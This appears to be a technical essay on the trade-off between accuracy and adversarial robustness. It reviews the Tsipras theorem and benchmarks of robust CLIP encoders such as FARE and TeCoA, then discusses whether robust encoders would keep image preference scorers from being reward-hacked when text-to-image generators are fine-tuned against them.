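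### A setting where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in one simple setting no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature is reliable, and $d$ others are weak:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

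With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift all the weak features against the label. The shifted features look exactly like those of the other class, so their average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of $x_1$, which would take a shift of more than 1.

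The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its accuracy without an attack is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy, the share of examples it gets right under attack, is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

This happens because the attacker creates inputs that also occur naturally. Without an attack, $x_1$ contradicts the weak features in 5% of examples, and in those cases the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on only 1% of all examples, so it can follow $x_1$ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, $x_1$ contradicts the weak features in 95% of examples, and in those cases $x_1$ is right. The conflicting inputs look the same with or without an attack, so the classifier still follows $x_1$ at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.2 \times 95\% = 19\%$.

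A classifier with 96% accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the classifier that gets 95% on both.

Something similar could happen in a preference scorer. If one generator usually wins the comparisons in the training data, faint traces of that generator in the pixels would help predict people's choices. An ordinary scorer would gain accuracy by using them, and an optimizer could add them to any picture.

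### Is the conflict inherent?

The theorem assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker is strong enough to reverse all the weak ones. If the attacker's limit were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 93% of the time. More training data doesn't help in this setting, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the data distribution. The theorem doesn't show whether photographs have this structure.

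*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict. It found that images of different classes in standard datasets differ by more than the perturbations researchers usually allow, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. It attributes the measured trade-off to training methods, which leave large gaps between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Adding dropout narrowed these gaps for two of the methods.

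Large distances between images don't prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, though. In the example above, two independent draws almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, far more than the 0.06 by which the attacker can change it. Any finite sample would therefore look well separated too, yet the theorem still applies to new examples. People are better evidence that such a classifier exists, since small perturbations barely affect them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

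*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists extra unlabelled data among the ways to reduce it. Results on CIFAR-10 show how much data and larger networks can help. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network classified 92.20% of test images correctly. Their network trained against changes of 8/255 classified 79.57% correctly, and 41.93% under attack. The top entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, used 300 million additional synthetic images and reaches 93.68%, and 73.71% under attack. It is more accurate than the 2018 ordinary network, although an ordinary network with the same size and data would probably do better still.

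Better training methods also matter. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs, including two with the same Swin-B architecture. The 2022 model classified 75.3% correctly without an attack and 38.8% under changes of 4/255, while the 2024 model classified 79.1% and 53.1% correctly. Much of the measured accuracy loss therefore reflects current methods, but none of these results shows that it could fall to zero.

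### The price on ImageNet and for CLIP

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust networks classify between 50% and 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, against a reference accuracy of 93.58%. Robustness explains only part of that gap, because the networks also differ in architecture and training. But *VanillaBench* still found a substantial loss of accuracy when it compared networks with the same or a similar architecture.

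CLIP is more relevant to image scorers. Its adversarially trained versions start from the same weights as the ordinary one. *Robust CLIP*, which introduced FARE, measured how accurately each version labels images by matching them to class names. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP encoder. The fractions in the first column are the largest change allowed to any pixel value during training.

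| Image encoder | ImageNet | 13 other datasets | Others, attack of 2/255 | Others, attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA gains accuracy on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, but it loses a lot on other datasets. FARE loses less, but its losses vary by dataset. The 4/255 version of FARE drops from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes of animals and vehicles. It drops from 79.2% to 58.1% on flower species and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. A preference scorer also has to make fine distinctions, so the average drop may understate how much accuracy it would lose.

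Weaker adversarial training reduces accuracy less. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), FARE averages 59.45% on 14 datasets, compared with 62.03% for ordinary CLIP. Under an attack of only 1/255, ordinary CLIP's accuracy falls to 0.05%. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a method that beats FARE's accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5% on average. The two papers use different test sets, so their figures can't be directly combined.

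Newer scorers are vision-language models, which also lose accuracy when their image encoder is made robust. *Robust CLIP* put FARE encoders into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. LLaVA's average score for captions and answers about images fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with the 2/255 version of FARE and to 65.0 with the 4/255 version. On a test of judging whether an object is present in a picture, its score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 84.5 to 80.8 and 76.3, respectively. This second loss would hurt a scorer that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for.

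### How FARE preserves CLIP's features

TeCoA loses accuracy outside ImageNet because it puts no constraint on captions other than ImageNet's class names. FARE instead targets the original features of each clean photograph, which don't depend on captions. Its permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so a low loss means the features are both stable under attack and close to the originals on clean images.

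*Robust CLIP* proves that this also preserves the similarity between images and captions. If $\phi$ is the original encoder, $\phi'$ the new one and $\psi$ the text encoder, then

$$\big|\cos(\phi'(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi'(x) - \phi(x)\|}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|,\, \|\phi'(x)\|\big)}.$$

The guarantee is loose. It allows the similarity to change by 0.2 if the features move by a tenth of their length, but in Ganz and Elad's editing test, ordinary CLIP's scores for a proper edit and for the unedited photograph differed by only 0.029. The measured accuracies are therefore a better guide than the theorem to how well FARE preserves CLIP's rankings.

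### Better agreement on which images look alike

Croce and colleagues tested how well robust and ordinary encoders match human judgments of which of two images looks more like a third, the reference. Besides NIGHTS, they used BAPPS, a collection of such judgments about small, distorted patches of photographs. They did not train the encoders on these judgments, and took each encoder's choice to be the image whose features were closer to those of the reference. The table shows results for CLIP with a ConvNeXt-B encoder, adversarially trained at 4/255.

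| Test | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 71.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Labels on 13 other datasets | 71.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| NIGHTS | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| NIGHTS, attack of 4/255 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 81.9 |
| BAPPS | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| BAPPS, attack of 4/255 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Finding photographs of the same Paris landmark | 74.6 | 64.1 | 58.8 |

Adversarial training made the networks worse at naming objects but better at judging similarity. Croce and colleagues found this improvement with every CLIP architecture they tried, and to a smaller extent with DINO. They suggest that the training suppresses features without semantic meaning and emphasizes ones closer to what people notice.

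Part of the difference may also come from how the tests use the features. A similarity score compares the complete feature lists, so every irrelevant feature adds noise and removing some helps. A classifier compares the image only with class names, which already excludes much of that noise. This would also explain why the advantage on NIGHTS disappeared after Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on it, since fine-tuning can make an ordinary encoder ignore irrelevant features.

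The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of similarity. The robust encoders were worse at retrieving landmarks, and on THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three objects, FARE scored 51.2% and ordinary CLIP 50.7%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* argues that robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories. None of these tests measures how well an encoder predicts which picture people like better, as a preference scorer must.

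### Why an aesthetic head inherits CLIP's weakness

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear layer, or head, with weights $w$ on CLIP's features $z(x)$, so its reward gradient is

$$\nabla_x s(x) = J(x)^\top w,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The head contributes only the fixed direction $w$. If an invisible pattern can move the features along $w$, the score rises, and the head has no way to tell that the picture looks the same. Training the head on more or better ratings changes the direction but not the encoder's sensitivity.

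The LAION detector for unsafe images has the same design, with a small four-layer network on CLIP's features, trained on 240,000 examples. It recognized 99.6% of unsafe images in Croce and colleagues' test. When they attacked the encoder and head together, with changes of up to 8/255, it recognized none. Even when the attack used only the encoder, the detector's accuracy fell to 28.2%.

A robust encoder limits this weakness for any linear head, because a perturbation $\delta$ can change the score by at most

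$$\|w\|\;\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|,$$

and adversarial training reduces the second factor. The first factor still matters. If ratings depend on a feature that varies little between pictures, the head may need a large weight on it, which would amplify whatever instability remains in the encoder.

Croce and colleagues trained a small nonlinear head on top of frozen ConvNeXt encoders to predict human similarity judgments from NIGHTS, without using any attacks in training. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, its predictions matched human judgments 90.2% of the time without an attack and 0% under attack. The figures were 92.5% and 78.2% with FARE, and 94.5% and 84.4% with TeCoA. For this task, a robust encoder was enough to make the complete scorer robust, with no loss of accuracy.

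### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published work that puts an aesthetic or preference head on a robust encoder and trains a generator against it. Ganz and Elad used robust CLIP as a target, but for similarity to a prompt. Mao and colleagues trained a generator against a head on DINO features, but the encoder wasn't robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) made CLIP's text encoder robust and tested it in text-to-image generation, where the encoder processes the prompt rather than scoring the image. Kim and Sim considered a robust preference scorer impractical and flattened an ordinary one instead.

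The experiment could start with three copies of one CLIP encoder: the original, one trained with FARE, and one trained in the same way on random perturbations of the same size. The third would show whether the worst-case perturbations matter or any noise in training has the same effect. Each copy would get the same kind of linear head, fitted to the same human ratings. Testing the heads on new ratings would measure the loss in accuracy, and attacking each complete scorer would test whether it is robust. The second check is worth making because *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks designed for one way of comparing images with text may fail against another, and that an encoder trained on such attacks is less robust.

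The next step would be to fine-tune Stable Diffusion against each scorer, once with DRaFT-1 and once with a policy gradient, and save checkpoints. The scorers' heads may use different scales, so equal scores wouldn't mean the generators had been optimized equally. People could instead compare pictures from checkpoints equally far from the original generator, without knowing which scorer was used in training. Scoring the pictures again after a slight blur would help reveal invisible patterns, and comparing pictures from many starting points would reveal diversity collapse.

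If adversarial noise causes most of the damage, the generator trained on the robust scorer should keep its quality for longer. If the damage comes mainly from strong colours and abstract textures, both generators should fail at about the same distance. The second result seems more likely with DRaFT, because its experiments show visible exaggerations more than meaningless noise. The robust scorer might help more with ReFL, where Zhang and colleagues saw fine noise. Diversity should still collapse in every run without a KL penalty or a similar restraint.

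### Ranking pictures and serving as a target

Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how developers use the scorer. Suppose its score is $r(x) = q(x) + e(x)$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e$ the error. To rank existing pictures, a scorer needs small errors on typical pictures, which is what a test on human choices measures. An optimizer instead looks for the picture $\hat x$ with the highest score among all those it can reach. If $x^*$ is the best of these pictures, then $r(\hat x) \ge r(x^*)$, and rearranging gives

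$$q(x^*) - q(\hat x) \;\le\; e(\hat x) - e(x^*).$$

The possible loss of quality depends on the scorer's errors on two particular pictures. Average accuracy is a poor guide to $e(\hat x)$, because the optimizer may have made a picture unlike any in the test set. Hong and colleagues chose HPS for their study of reward hacking because it correlates strongly with human preference, and training on it still produced oversaturated colours.

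An ordinary scorer can be better for choosing among existing pictures and a robust one better for optimization, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true quality of a generator's pictures has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorers' errors on those pictures have standard deviations of 0.3 for the ordinary scorer and 0.5 for the robust one. If each scorer picks the best of 100 existing pictures, the true quality of the ordinary scorer's choice averages 2.40 above the mean, compared with 2.24 for the robust scorer's. But suppose optimization can also produce an invisible pattern, absent from the generator's usual output, that adds 3.1 points to the ordinary scorer's score without improving the picture. No such pattern can add more than 0.5 to the robust scorer's score.

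A robust scorer makes fewer such errors but doesn't avoid them all. Under attacks of 4/255, the best version of FARE in the table still mislabels about two thirds of the images outside ImageNet.

Developers could optimize pictures against the robust scorer, then use the more accurate ordinary scorer to choose among the results. None of those pictures would have been optimized against the ordinary scorer. If the robust scorer were made with FARE, however, this final selection would do little to catch visible biases, because the two scorers would share many of them.
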